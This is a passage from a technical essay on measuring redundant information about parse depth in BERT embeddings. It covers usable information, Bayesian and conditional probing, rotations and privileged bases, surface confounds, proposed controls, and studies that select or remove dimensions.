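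Usable information is written with an arrow because, unlike mutual information, it is not symmetric. Processing can also increase it, which violates the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it, so it has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text. But it contains almost no usable information for a decoder that can read language but not break codes, and deciphering it creates some. Similarly, a layer of BERT can create usable information about depth even though the sentence already determined the depth. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) treat usable information as the right quantity to measure, not as an approximation to mutual information, because mutual information can be the same for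 a tangled representation and one that a linear classifier can read.

The procedure recommended at the end of the previous section, H(D) minus a probe's cross-entropy on held-out sentences, estimates usable information if the probe comes from the class V, as Hewitt and colleagues explain. The estimate tends to be too low, because the trained probe can be no better on average than the best decoder in the class. Xu and colleagues also bound the error when the same data serve for both fitting and evaluation. One part of their bound grows with the complexity of the class. The other depends on the number of examples, and for 120,000 independent examples it is about 0.09 nats with 98% confidence, if no decoder ever gives the correct depth a probability below e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. (Words from the same sentence aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

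MINE fits into this picture as well. One can turn its network's scores, T(z,d), into a decoder:

f[z](d) = p(d) e^T(z,d) / A(z), where A(z) = Σ p(d′) e^T(z,d′)

The information this decoder extracts is the average of T over real pairs minus the average of ln A(z). MINE instead subtracts the logarithm of the average of A(z), which is always at least as large. So without sampling errors or memorization, MINE's estimate could not exceed the usable information for decoders built from that network.

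### A redundancy score based on usable information

Putting usable information in place of mutual information gives

R_V = I_V(Z1→D) + I_V(Z2→D) − I_V(Z→D)

This score is built from the definition above, and no published version of it seems to exist. The closest approach may be one that *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* mentions.

 According to that 2022 paper, the approach can estimate redundant information from high-dimensional sources when the target has few dimensions, as parse depth does.

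For R_V to make sense, any decoder that reads one half must also be available for the whole embedding, where it ignores the other half. A linear decoder can do this by setting half of its weights to zero. The whole then has at least as much usable information as either half, so R_V cannot exceed the smaller of the two halves' values. The lower limit also carries over, so R_V is at least I_V(Z1→D) + I_V(Z2→D) − H(D).

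The earlier example of two uncorrelated but sufficient halves shows how R_V differs from R. Z1 is +1 for deep words and −1 for shallow ones. Z2 has absolute value 1 for deep words and 2 for shallow ones, with a random sign. Suppose deep and shallow words are equally common. A linear decoder (here, logistic regression) classifies the words perfectly from Z1 but can do no better than guess from Z2, because deep words lie at −1 and +1, shallow words lie at −2 and +2, and no single threshold separates them. If the decoder can also square its inputs, a threshold is enough, because squaring Z2 gives 1 for deep words and 4 for shallow ones.

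| Decoders allowed | Z1 | Z2 | Z1 and Z2 together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function (mutual information) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Linear | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Linear, with squared inputs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

(All values are in nats.)

The two scores can have opposite signs. Suppose each half contains its own copy of the property in the form of Z2 above, so that R is 0.69. Suppose each half also contains one of the two dimensions from the earlier example of shared noise, where the difference between them shows whether a word is deep or shallow. A linear decoder gets almost nothing from either half alone but recovers the property exactly from both together, so R_V is about −0.69.

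### The choice of decoder

Measured redundancy depends on the class of decoders, and a poor choice can create false redundancy as well as hide real redundancy. Suppose that the two halves contain independent bits, A and B, and the property consists of both bits. If each decoder may read only one dimension, it extracts 0.69 nats from either half and also 0.69 from the whole. The measured redundancy, R_V, is then 0.69 nats, although the halves share no information. The class must therefore include decoders that can combine the halves as well as read each one.

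Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the embedding encodes the property, and deliberately avoid saying which class is correct. A positive R_V for linear decoders supports the claim that a linear decoder can read some of the same information in both halves. As the class grows towards all possible functions, R_V approaches the exact score and stops depending on the model.

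Sutter and colleagues describe the same difficulty in experiments that intervene on a network to find out which algorithm it implements. The experimenter needs a map between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables. They prove that if the map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. On a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, they also found maps that worked 100% of the time for models with random weights. They see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. However, the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as training progressed, so the complexity of the simplest decoder that works may be informative about the model even when the existence of a decoder is not. An experimenter could therefore report R_V for several classes of decoder, starting with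 linear ones, on both the trained model and an untrained copy.

### Limiting the data instead of the decoder

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reply to the earlier paper by Pimentel and colleagues in a different way. They object that restricting probes to linear ones seems arbitrary, and propose to limit how much the decoder knows about the task. Their decoder is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over its parameters and updates it on N labelled examples, d_N. Bayesian mutual information is the resulting improvement in its predictions:

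I_θ(Z→D|d_N) = H_θ(D|d_N) − H_θ(D|Z,d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies, which measure the agent's forecasts against the true distribution. The value can be negative, because an agent with mistaken beliefs can predict worse with the embedding than without it. In a simple version of their example, two fair coins are independent, but the agent believes the second matches the first two-thirds of the time. Seeing the first coin raises the agent's average surprise about the second from 0.693 to 0.752 nats, so the first coin gives the agent −0.059 nats of information about the second.

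Under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges with unlimited data to ordinary mutual information if the agent's prior allows for the true distribution, and otherwise to usable information for the class of decoders that the prior allows. To measure how fast it rises with more data, Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 training-set sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They compared BERT and two similar models with fastText and with a fixed random vector for each word. On English parts of speech, the random vectors eventually came close to fastText, as they should if both determine the word, but they needed far more data. For labelling grammatical links with very little data, BERT and the two similar models had negative information, because their long vectors made it easy for the probes to overfit.

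This approach handles the lookup table well. A probe can learn a simple code for depth from a modest sample and apply it to new sentences, but learning arbitrary serial numbers for some sentences doesn't help it with others. A redundancy score computed at each sample size (again a construction) would distinguish a copy that is easy to learn from one that exists only in principle. The analyst still has to choose a network and a prior, and in practice Pimentel and Cotterell approximated the Bayesian agent with a single best set of parameters.

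Small samples also bias such a score towards redundancy, because the whole embedding has twice as many dimensions as either half and a probe may overfit it more. If the value for the whole falls below that of the better half, one could raise it to match, because a decoder can ignore the other half. But the score would then indicate complete redundancy even if the halves held different information that the probe had too little data to combine.

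## How the choice of split and property shapes the result

Even with a perfect estimator and an agreed class of decoders, the analyst still has to choose where to split the embedding and which property to measure. Either choice can change a redundancy score from high to zero for the same model.

### One bit on two sets of axes

Take an embedding with two dimensions that encodes one bit, s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit lies along the diagonal, and each dimension has its own independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2:

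z₁ = s/√2 + noise

z₂ = s/√2 + noise

The signal in each dimension is 0.71, about three and a half times the noise, so reading only the sign of z₁ gives the wrong bit about once in 5,000 cases. Each dimension alone carries almost all of the 0.693 nats in a fair bit, and so do the two together. So if Z1 is the first dimension and Z2 the second, R is about 0.69 nats, almost the maximum.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new dimensions are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2:

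(z₁ + z₂)/√2 = s + noise

(z₁ − z₂)/√2 = noise

The two noise terms are again independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first new dimension has all of the signal and the second has none, so R is exactly 0. A rotation preserves the distance between any two points and can be reversed, so the embedding carries the same information as before, and a linear decoder recovers it equally well.

| Where the bit lies | Noise | I(Z1;s) | I(Z2;s) | I(Z;s) | R |
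|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 11.5 degrees from the first axis | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Along the first axis | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| On the diagonal | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

(Information is in nats. The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

Even a slight tilt away from the axis gives a clearly positive score. The score also depends on the noise, as the last row shows. When the signal is weak, the two dimensions together predict the property better than either does alone, and R is small even on the diagonal.

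Even exact copies are redundant only relative to a set of axes. If an embedding consists of one vector written out twice, rotating each number together with its copy by 45 degrees turns the first half into the original vector times √2 and the second half into all zeros, so R falls from its maximum to zero.

### Directions in 768 dimensions

A random direction in 768 dimensions has a small component in nearly all of them, typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, of its length. On average, half of its squared length falls in the first 384 dimensions, and the standard deviation of that share is 2.5 percentage points. Fewer than one random direction in 10,000 has less than 40% of its squared length in one of the halves.

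A bit stored along such a direction behaves like the one in the diagonal example. Projecting each half of the embedding onto its part of the direction gives two numbers, each with a signal of about 0.71 and the same noise as before. R is again 0.69 nats, even though the bit is stored along a single direction. R would be zero only if that direction lay entirely within the first 384 dimensions or the last 384.

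If BERT's dimensions are no more meaningful than random directions, almost any property that it encodes strongly should pass the test, however the experimenter splits the dimensions. A positive result would then be almost certain before the test is run.

### Whether a transformer's dimensions are special

A model has a privileged basis if its own dimensions have some significance that randomly rotated axes would lack. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why theory predicts that the residual stream has no such basis. Every component of a transformer reads the running vector through one matrix and writes back to it through another, so one could rotate the vector, adjust all the matrices to compensate, and get the same function with different coordinates. According to *ARO* (2026), this is exact only if the normalization step treats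 all dimensions alike and the same rotation applies in every layer, as well as at the input and the output.

BERT doesn't quite meet these conditions. Its normalization step, LayerNorm, multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor, or gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists such gains among the few parts of a transformer that can't absorb a rotation. BERT also applies the gains to the running vector itself, so we can't simply move them into the next matrix.

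Experiments show that training still gives the dimensions some significance. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the running vector in a model with 200 million parameters. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and should be 3 if the features of the text lie along random directions. It was far higher, because a few dimensions took extreme values. After a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all dimensions alike did not remove the effect, and rotating this entire modified model hardly changed its predictions.

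They suspect Adam, the usual training method, which scales the update to each weight separately. Other experiments support this. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had no privileged basis. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a variant of Adam that scales updates in a rotated basis almost eliminated the extreme values. Adam may not be the only cause, though, since *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes changes to the architecture that make the values much smaller even when training with Adam.

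A few extreme dimensions don't show that linguistic information in general lines up with the axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 models. They matched each dimension of one model with the dimension of another that correlated best with it on training sentences, then measured each pair's correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one of the models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original dimensions and 0.25 after rotation. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs.

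For syntax, De Varda and colleagues measured how well the best single dimension distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The models' own dimensions again did slightly better than rotated ones (a difference in correlation of 0.018), and this held in every model. But a rotation fitted to the task did much better than either. Linear decoders also relied on fewer dimensions before rotation than after it. The advantage of the original dimensions was close to zero in networks with random weights, so most of it comes from training. They call the axes "partially canonical". They did not test BERT, but they did test four sizes of GPT-2, which also has per-dimension gains.

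McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict this. McCann compared nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, trained from different random seeds, and concluded that their coordinates differ by an essentially random rotation. A tool trained to reconstruct one copy's vectors from a dictionary of features did worse than a constant guess on another copy. After the best-fitting rotation between the two copies, it did almost as well as on the original. McCann's evidence that the rotation is random is its distance from no rotation at all and its eigenvalues. Both would look almost the same if the second copy had the first one's dimensions in a different order. De Varda and colleagues match dimensions regardless of their order, so they can detect a modest agreement that McCann's measures would miss.

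Syntactic information in these models thus lines up with single dimensions slightly more than it would by chance, but far less than it could. If BERT is similar, most of the directions that matter for parse depth should extend into both halves, so the score should be positive.

The rotation example is a weaker objection to the result for the grid-world agents. Each agent is a recurrent network that multiplies its state by a separate gate in every dimension. The rest of the network could not compensate for a rotation of that state, so the state's individual dimensions have a role by design.

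### The cut between dimensions 384 and 385

Even a model with strongly privileged dimensions may have no natural halves, because the numbering of the dimensions is arbitrary. If dimensions 10 and 700 are swapped throughout BERT, in every matrix and every gain, it computes the same function. Its starting weights are random and Adam applies the same update rule to every dimension, so training doesn't favour low-numbered dimensions.

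There are about 2 × 10²²⁹ ways to divide 768 dimensions into two equal halves, and Tucker and colleagues tried one. In their defence, the arbitrary numbering makes "first half against second half" as good as a random draw, and nothing suggests that they searched for a cut that worked. But it is a single draw. The question-answering and inference models started from the weights of the original BERT and kept its numbering, so they don't count as further draws. (The five pairs of grid-world agents do, since each pair started from scratch.)

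Testing every halving is unnecessary. If 59 random halvings all gave a positive score, one could be 95% confident that at least 95% of all halvings would. An analyst who searches for the halving with the highest or lowest score should choose it using some sentences and report its score on others, because the most extreme of many noisy estimates is partly due to chance.

When BERT's dimensions are split at random, which part gets the most unusual ones depends on chance. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) examines two dimensions of BERT-base, 308 and 381, whose LayerNorm parameters are unusually large in layer after layer. Setting those parameters to zero, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, lowered accuracy on an inference task from 84.5% to 58.4%. Doing the same to two random dimensions had no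 effect. *BERT Busters* (2021) attributes the phenomenon to large gains and biases that fall in the same dimension throughout the model. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), which looks for outliers in the attention weights, counts 11 dimensions in BERT-base that stand out in at least three layers.

The outlier dimensions 308 and 381 both fall in the first half of Tucker and colleagues' split. In a BERT trained from another random seed, Puccetti and colleagues found the outliers at 218 and 674, one in each half, so whether the split separates them can depend on the training run. The size of dimension 381 also correlates with how often the word occurred in the training text, most strongly in layers 4 to 6, and Tucker and colleagues used layer 4. It is unknown whether these dimensions affected the estimates, but an extreme value among 384 inputs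 can make a network harder to train, which might explain part of the first half's lower score in the original BERT.

### What remains of the claim

Tucker and colleagues claim only that the first 384 numbers and the last 384 share some information about depth. The rotation example doesn't contradict this, because z₁ and z₂ both reveal the bit on the original axes. The claim is also enough to support their warning about experiments that edit one source of information while the model uses another. A probe could use only z₁ and the model only z₂, whether we describe them as two copies or as one diagonal direction.

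A positive score doesn't show that BERT learned a second copy of the information, or how many copies there are, and the 2.1 nats measured for the original BERT apply only to the axes used to split the embedding. In their paper on game-playing agents, Tucker and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a 32-dimensional vector in which two neurons encode the same property identically. The test can't distinguish this kind of duplication from a single direction with components in both halves of the vector.

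Their remark that other subsets could characterize the redundancy better doesn't strengthen the claim either, since other subsets might also show less redundancy. If rotated axes also count, almost any embedding that clearly encodes a property will pass on some split, so finding one that passes is weak evidence. Knowing how R varies over many splits would be more informative.

### Surface properties that predict depth

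The choice of property also matters, because parse depth is related to much simpler facts about a word. "The" nearly always depends on a noun, so it is rarely shallow. The main verb is usually the root, and words near the start of an English sentence tend to be closer to the root than words near the end. If both halves of an embedding encode the word's identity, they will share information about depth even if neither encodes anything about the parse tree.

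To test for this, one can hold the simpler variable fixed. Let W be a surface variable such as the word itself, its part of speech or its position. The conditional redundancy score is

R_W = I(Z1;D|W) + I(Z2;D|W) − I(Z;D|W)

It measures how much the halves overlap in what they reveal about depth to someone who already knows W.

In the airline sentence, let W be a word's class. Four words are nouns ("United", "morning", "flights" and "Houston"), with depths 1, 2, 1 and 2. One is a verb ("canceled"), with depth 0. Two are function words ("the" and "to"), with depths 2 and 3. Knowing the class reduces the uncertainty about depth from 1.277 to 0.594 nats, so W provides 0.683 nats of information about depth. Suppose both halves record the class and nothing else. Then R is 0.683 nats, which looks like perfect redundancy, but R_W is zero because neither half provides any information about depth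 beyond the class.

Conditioning can also raise the score. Suppose the words in each class occur at two depths, and both halves encode only whether a word is at the deeper one, as "morning", "Houston" and "to" are.

| What both halves record | R | R_W, with word class held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The word's class | 0.683 | 0 |
| Whether the word is deep for its class | 0.410 | 0.594 |

(All values are in nats.)

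In the second row, the halves share exactly the information about depth that the word's class leaves out, which is closer to what people mean by redundant syntax. The ordinary score wrongly ranks this case below the other.

The published figures do limit how much a surface variable could explain. Each half's conditional information is at least I(Z1;D) − I(W;D), or the same with Z2, and the whole can't carry more than H(D|W). It follows that

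R_W ≥ I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D) − H(D) − I(W;D)

For the original BERT, the halves' estimates add up to 4.8 nats. If the entropy of depth were 2.8 nats, the minimum consistent with the highest estimates, W would need to carry at least 2.0 nats about depth to reduce R_W to zero. That would cut the uncertainty from the equivalent of 16 equally likely depths to about two, which a word's class or position surely can't do. But this argument depends on the estimates, and memorized training data may have inflated them. If the halves actually carried 1.5 nats each and the entropy were 2.2, a surface variable carrying 0.8 nats could account for all the redundancy that these figures guarantee.

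### Conditional probing

To account for surface information, researchers usually train one probe on the embedding and another on a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and report the difference. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference is misleading when the embedding and the baseline hold different parts of the property. In the second row of the table above, the embedding carries 0.410 nats about depth and the word class carries 0.683. The difference is −0.273 nats, although the embedding supplies everything about depth that the class does not.

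In their alternative, conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline joined to the embedding, and the other receives the baseline joined to a string of zeros. The difference between the two probes' scores estimates how much usable information the embedding adds, which is 0.594 nats in the example.

Using conditioning instead of subtraction changed the pattern across layers for part of speech, but not for names or sentiment. In ELMo, an older model with two context-dependent layers, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech in the first of these layers and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline was a loss of information that the word's fixed vector already supplied. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, part-of-speech information beyond the fixed vectors also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.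 Hewitt and colleagues did not test parse depth.

A conditional redundancy score takes four probes instead of two, because the chain rule turns the definition of R_W into

R_W = I(Z1,W;D) + I(Z2,W;D) − I(Z,W;D) − I(W;D)

The four probes receive W alone, W with the first half of the embedding, W with the second half, and W with the whole embedding. Zeros fill the missing parts so that all four probes have the same form. The score combines the errors of all four, so a small positive or negative value means little.

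### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the best score achievable from everything the model received, and the gap between them is the headroom. Garg reports the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

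Garg uses explained variance and accuracy, but the same calculation applies to nats. In the airline sentence, with word class as the simple input, the floor is 0.683 nats, the ceiling is 1.277 and the headroom is 0.594. A probe that extracts 0.9 nats from an embedding recovers 70% of the available information but only 37% of the headroom.

Several well-known probing results look different on this scale. One study probed Llama-2 for the coordinates of places in New York City and scored 0.22 with the smaller model and 0.36 with the larger. Garg reached 0.33 from fragments of the place names alone, so those scores are not evidence that the models contain a map of the city. For places around the world, however, the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom. In another study, probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy,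 but a classifier given only the conversation text reached 92% to 98%.

The share of headroom has the same weakness as subtraction if the probe's only input is the embedding. The halves that encode whether a word is deep for its class would score −46%. Garg also defines a conditional version, in which the probe gets the simple inputs too, and the same halves score 100% on it.

The answer also depends on which inputs count as simple. Garg recommends choosing them before looking at any probe scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting results for a series of input sets, each containing the one before. For parse depth, the series might start with word class, then add the word itself, its position, and the words on either side. The series ends with the whole sentence, which nearly determines the depth of every word. The floor then meets the ceiling and R_W is close to zero for any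 model, so the interesting result is how early in the series the redundancy disappears.

### Surface biases in syntactic probes

Structural probes pick up surface cues. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probes did worse on long and deep links in ordinary text, so they built 80,000 artificial sentences to separate the possible causes. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increases the distance between subject and verb without adding a competing noun. When the subject and verb were three words apart, the probes' accuracy on the link between them fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second noun beside the verb, like "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves", also caused errors. The words' predictability had little effect.

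The probes predicted links rather than depths, and they still recovered far more links than a method that joins neighbouring words, so they used more than word order. But position clearly contributes to what a decoder extracts as "syntax". If both halves of an embedding encode position, some of the information they share about depth will come from position.

Choosing test sentences carefully can remove a confound without statistical adjustment. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used triples such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, the lower subject ("him" or "he") is one link from its verb. But in all 13 models tested, the probe put the two words closest together in the third sentence and furthest apart in the second. The probe was trained only on tree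 distances, so it was responding to something in the embeddings that tree distance leaves out. Chen and Chin argue that this is a finer kind of clause structure from another theory of grammar. A decoder trained on depth may similarly use related properties, and the two halves of an embedding may share those properties instead of depth itself.

One could design sentences for the redundancy test in the same way. In "Yesterday the dog barked loudly", "barked" is the root. In "Sue said dogs barked loudly", it is the same word in the same position of a sentence of the same length, but its depth is 1. If each half could tell such pairs apart across many verbs and sentence patterns, the word and its position couldn't be the reason. (The pair still differs in the neighbouring words, so a thorough design would vary those as well.)

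### The annotation scheme

A word's depth also depends on the annotation scheme. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared two schemes on the same sentences in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly to one another, while its surface-syntactic variant (SUD) places function words higher in the tree. In "The dog has chased him from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and attaches "room" to it, at depth 1. SUD makes "has" the root, with "chased" below it, "from" below "chased", and "room" below "from", at depth 3.

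On average, the longest path from the root in an English sentence was 3.48 links under UD and 5.11 under SUD. Across the 13 languages, the averages were 4.20 and 5.91. Probes trained on a multilingual BERT recovered UD trees more accurately than SUD trees in most languages, by 3 percentage points on average in layer 7, but they recovered SUD trees more accurately in Basque and Turkish.

The annotation scheme can change a redundancy score R in two ways. A scheme with taller trees spreads words over more depths, which raises the entropy H(D) and therefore the maximum R. Comparisons between schemes should therefore use R as a share of H(D). The scheme also changes how surface variables relate to depth. For example, an auxiliary such as "has" is often the root under SUD but hangs below the main verb under UD, so the same word indicates different depths.

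These heights also add to the doubts about the BERT estimates. The highest of those estimates imply an average depth above 5.6 links, but in the English corpus used by Kulmizev and colleagues, even the deepest word of a typical sentence is fewer than 5.6 links from the root. Newspaper sentences are longer and have taller trees, but the gap is large.

### Controls

Each control below would take little more than another run of Tucker and colleagues' estimator. They should all use held-out sentences and decoders of limited power.

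| Control | What to do | Outcome that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits | Recompute R for several dozen random halvings | R is near zero for many of them, so the published result depends on where the cut happened to fall |
| Random rotations | Rotate the whole embedding at random, then cut it in half | R is as high as before, so the score reflects information spread over many dimensions and not copies in particular ones |
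| Untrained model | Use the same architecture with random weights | R is about as high, so it owes little to anything BERT learned |
| Shuffled depths | Shuffle the depths among the words once, then train the estimator on them | Either half appears to carry information, so the estimator is unreliable |
| Arbitrary labels | Give every word in the vocabulary a fixed random "depth" | R is about as high as for real depth, so the test may only be detecting that both halves identify the word |
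| Surface variables | Compute R_W for word class, then for the word, its position and its neighbours | R_W falls to near zero early in the series, so the halves share surface information and little about the tree |

(The random labels should be about as varied as real depths, because R can't exceed the entropy of the property. For rotations, the estimate for the whole embedding provides an extra check. The first layer of Tucker and colleagues' network can undo any rotation, so if that estimate changes by more than it does between ordinary runs, the fault lies in the training of the estimator.)

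## What selecting and removing dimensions shows

The redundancy score compares three estimates of mutual information, any of which can be inaccurate. A simpler approach is to keep some of an embedding's dimensions, discard the rest, and check how well a classifier still predicts a linguistic property. Researchers have done this with many models and usually call the dimensions neurons.

Showing redundancy requires finding several separate sets of dimensions that each predict the property as well as the whole embedding does. If an experimenter stops after finding one small set, the remaining dimensions may contain other sets that do equally well, or they may be irrelevant to the property.

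### Small sets chosen for a linguistic property

Dalvi and colleagues ranked all 9,984 dimensions of BERT-base by their weights in a linear classifier, then retrained the classifier on only the top-ranked dimensions to find the smallest set that kept 97% of the full accuracy. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used a similar ranking but set the permitted loss of accuracy in percentage points.

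| Property | Dimensions needed to keep 97% of full accuracy (Dalvi) | To lose about 2 points (Durrani) | To lose at most 0.5 points (Durrani) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 290 | 250 | 400 |
| Semantic tags | 330 | 250 | 400 |
| Chunking (grouping words into phrases) | 750 | 600 | 1,000 |
| CCG tags | 330 | 698 | 1,500 |

CCG tags, which describe a word's syntactic role in its sentence, are the closest of the four to parse depth. Predicting them takes 330 to 1,500 dimensions, depending mostly on how much loss of accuracy the experimenter accepts, though the two studies also tuned their classifiers differently. All these figures concern linguistic properties, but each describes a single sufficient set of dimensions.

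The sets also draw on 13 layers at once, so they don't show how much of any one embedding is spare. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier on one layer at a time, they found sufficient sets that don't overlap. On the word-level tasks, up to 11 of the 13 layers each came within 1% of the accuracy of all the layers together. But each layer of BERT builds on the one before, so we would expect neighbouring layers to repeat some information. This is redundancy between successive embeddings of a word, whereas Tucker and colleagues looked for redundancy within one embedding.

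In another experiment, Dalvi and colleagues selected dimensions without using labels. They grouped dimensions whose values rise and fall together, or in opposite directions, and kept one at random from each group. They could discard 85% of BERT's dimensions this way without lowering the average accuracy across their tasks. The discarded dimensions may have been far from duplicates of those kept, because the threshold allowed an average correlation as low as about 0.3 within a group, and two dimensions with a correlation of 0.3 share only 9% of their variance. The remaining 15% is also about 1,500 dimensions, nearly twice the length of a single embedding.

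In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) selected dimensions from a single layer, the last one of multilingual BERT, for properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They built the set for each property greedily, adding at each step the dimension that most improved predictions on held-out words. Choosing 50 dimensions this way with an ordinary neural probe would require training about 38,400 probes per property. They avoided this by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the embeddings for each value of the property, such as past and present tense. They could then get the distribution for any subset of dimensions without refitting, by deleting the other dimensions' entries from the mean and covariance.

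On average, adding dimensions brought only small gains after about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and after about 10 dimensions of fastText's fixed word vectors. Two dimensions of fastText carried about 31% of the entropy of a property, roughly twice as much as two dimensions of BERT. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to about 5 percentage points. BERT therefore spreads this information more widely than fastText. This does not show that BERT repeats the information, because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for one good set of dimensions per property and did not delete it to search for a second.

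Part of the flattening may also come from the probe. Real embeddings don't exactly follow a normal distribution, and the estimates of mutual information fell after a certain number of dimensions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report the best value reached so far, so their main curves can level off but can't fall.

### What the leftover dimensions can do

The most direct tests of redundancy examine the dimensions outside the best set. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of BERT's dimensions, either the best, the worst or a random selection, and set the rest to zero. Accuracy on part of speech was 96% with all the dimensions, 90% with the best 20% and only 28% with a random 20%. Accuracy on CCG tags was 92% with all the dimensions, 75% with the best 20% and 71% with a random 20%. They interpret the good result for random dimensions on CCG tags as a sign that the network distributes complex syntactic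 information widely, which causes redundancy.

However, they did not retrain the classifier after setting dimensions to zero, and retraining can raise accuracy a lot. On CCG tags, the best 20% of dimensions gave 75% accuracy without retraining, while the best 15% gave 92% with it. A random fifth of the dimensions might also have done much better on part of speech with its own classifier. The low scores show that this classifier relied on the missing dimensions, not that the remaining ones lacked the information.

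Durrani and colleagues also ran a version of the arbitrary-labels control described earlier, giving each word in the vocabulary a random fixed tag. With all 9,984 dimensions, the classifier predicted these tags with about 82% accuracy. With the 400 dimensions selected for part of speech, this fell to 64%, while accuracy on the real tags hardly changed. Much of the information a classifier can use in the full set is therefore about word identity, and selecting dimensions for a linguistic property removes some of that information.

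In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of several linguistic properties, such as "The bird flew away" and "A bird flew away" for definiteness. They averaged BERT's final-layer embeddings over each sentence, ranked the 768 dimensions by how strongly they separated the two sentences in a pair, and trained separate classifiers on different parts of the ranking.

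| Property | Accuracy with all 768 dimensions | Top dimensions needed for 95% of that accuracy | Accuracy with the bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | 94.5% | 25 | 54.3% |
| Factuality ("is red" or "could be red") | 99.8% | 4 | 59.8% |

Since guessing gives 50%, the bottom 100 dimensions contain very little that a linear classifier can use. This rules out the strongest form of redundancy, in which any sizeable group of dimensions would be enough for classification. It doesn't rule out several copies of the information among the other 668, because Karwa and Singh picked the bottom 100 for being uninformative.

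Another of their tests suggests that some of the information is redundant. They used the top 25 dimensions for one property to predict another. The top 25 for intensifiers (as in "surprisingly easy") predicted definiteness with 84% accuracy, about nine-tenths of the whole vector's accuracy. This was the best result from dimensions chosen for a different property, and those 25 may overlap with the top 25 for definiteness, so it is weak evidence that a second set of dimensions is enough to predict definiteness.

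### Random subsets

If random subsets of a layer perform well on average, the parts of a randomly divided layer also perform well on average, as noted earlier for halves. Random selection is therefore a better test for redundancy than a search for the best subset.

Nanda and colleagues tested random subsets of dimensions in image models. The layer before the output of ResNet50, a standard network for classifying photographs, has 2,048 dimensions. A linear classifier trained on a random 20% of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A random 10% was enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy, so the layer could hold ten separate parts that each reach that level. But on a dataset with 102 kinds of flowers, reaching 90% of the full accuracy took 80% of the dimensions, so the layer could not hold even two such parts. A layer's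 redundancy may therefore vary greatly with the task.

The redundancy gradually disappeared when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers. When the layer had only eight dimensions, the classifier needed about 90% of them to perform almost as well as it did with all eight. Discarding dimensions also hurt a few classes much more than others, which average accuracy doesn't show. In a similar test on parse depth, a random subset of dimensions might work well for common depths and fail on rare ones.

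These results support the claim that many separate subsets are sufficient, within a tolerance. But they concern task performance in image models, and even there they don't show that the network has learned several copies of the same information. For example, a bit, +1 or −1, could be encoded along a single direction spread evenly over all of a layer's dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each dimension. A random fraction f of the dimensions contains about a fraction f of the direction's squared length, so the signal in that subset is about √f and the noise is still 0.2.

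| Dimensions kept | Signal divided by noise | Accuracy of a linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | more than 99.99% |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 99.4% |
| A tenth | 1.58 | 94.3% |

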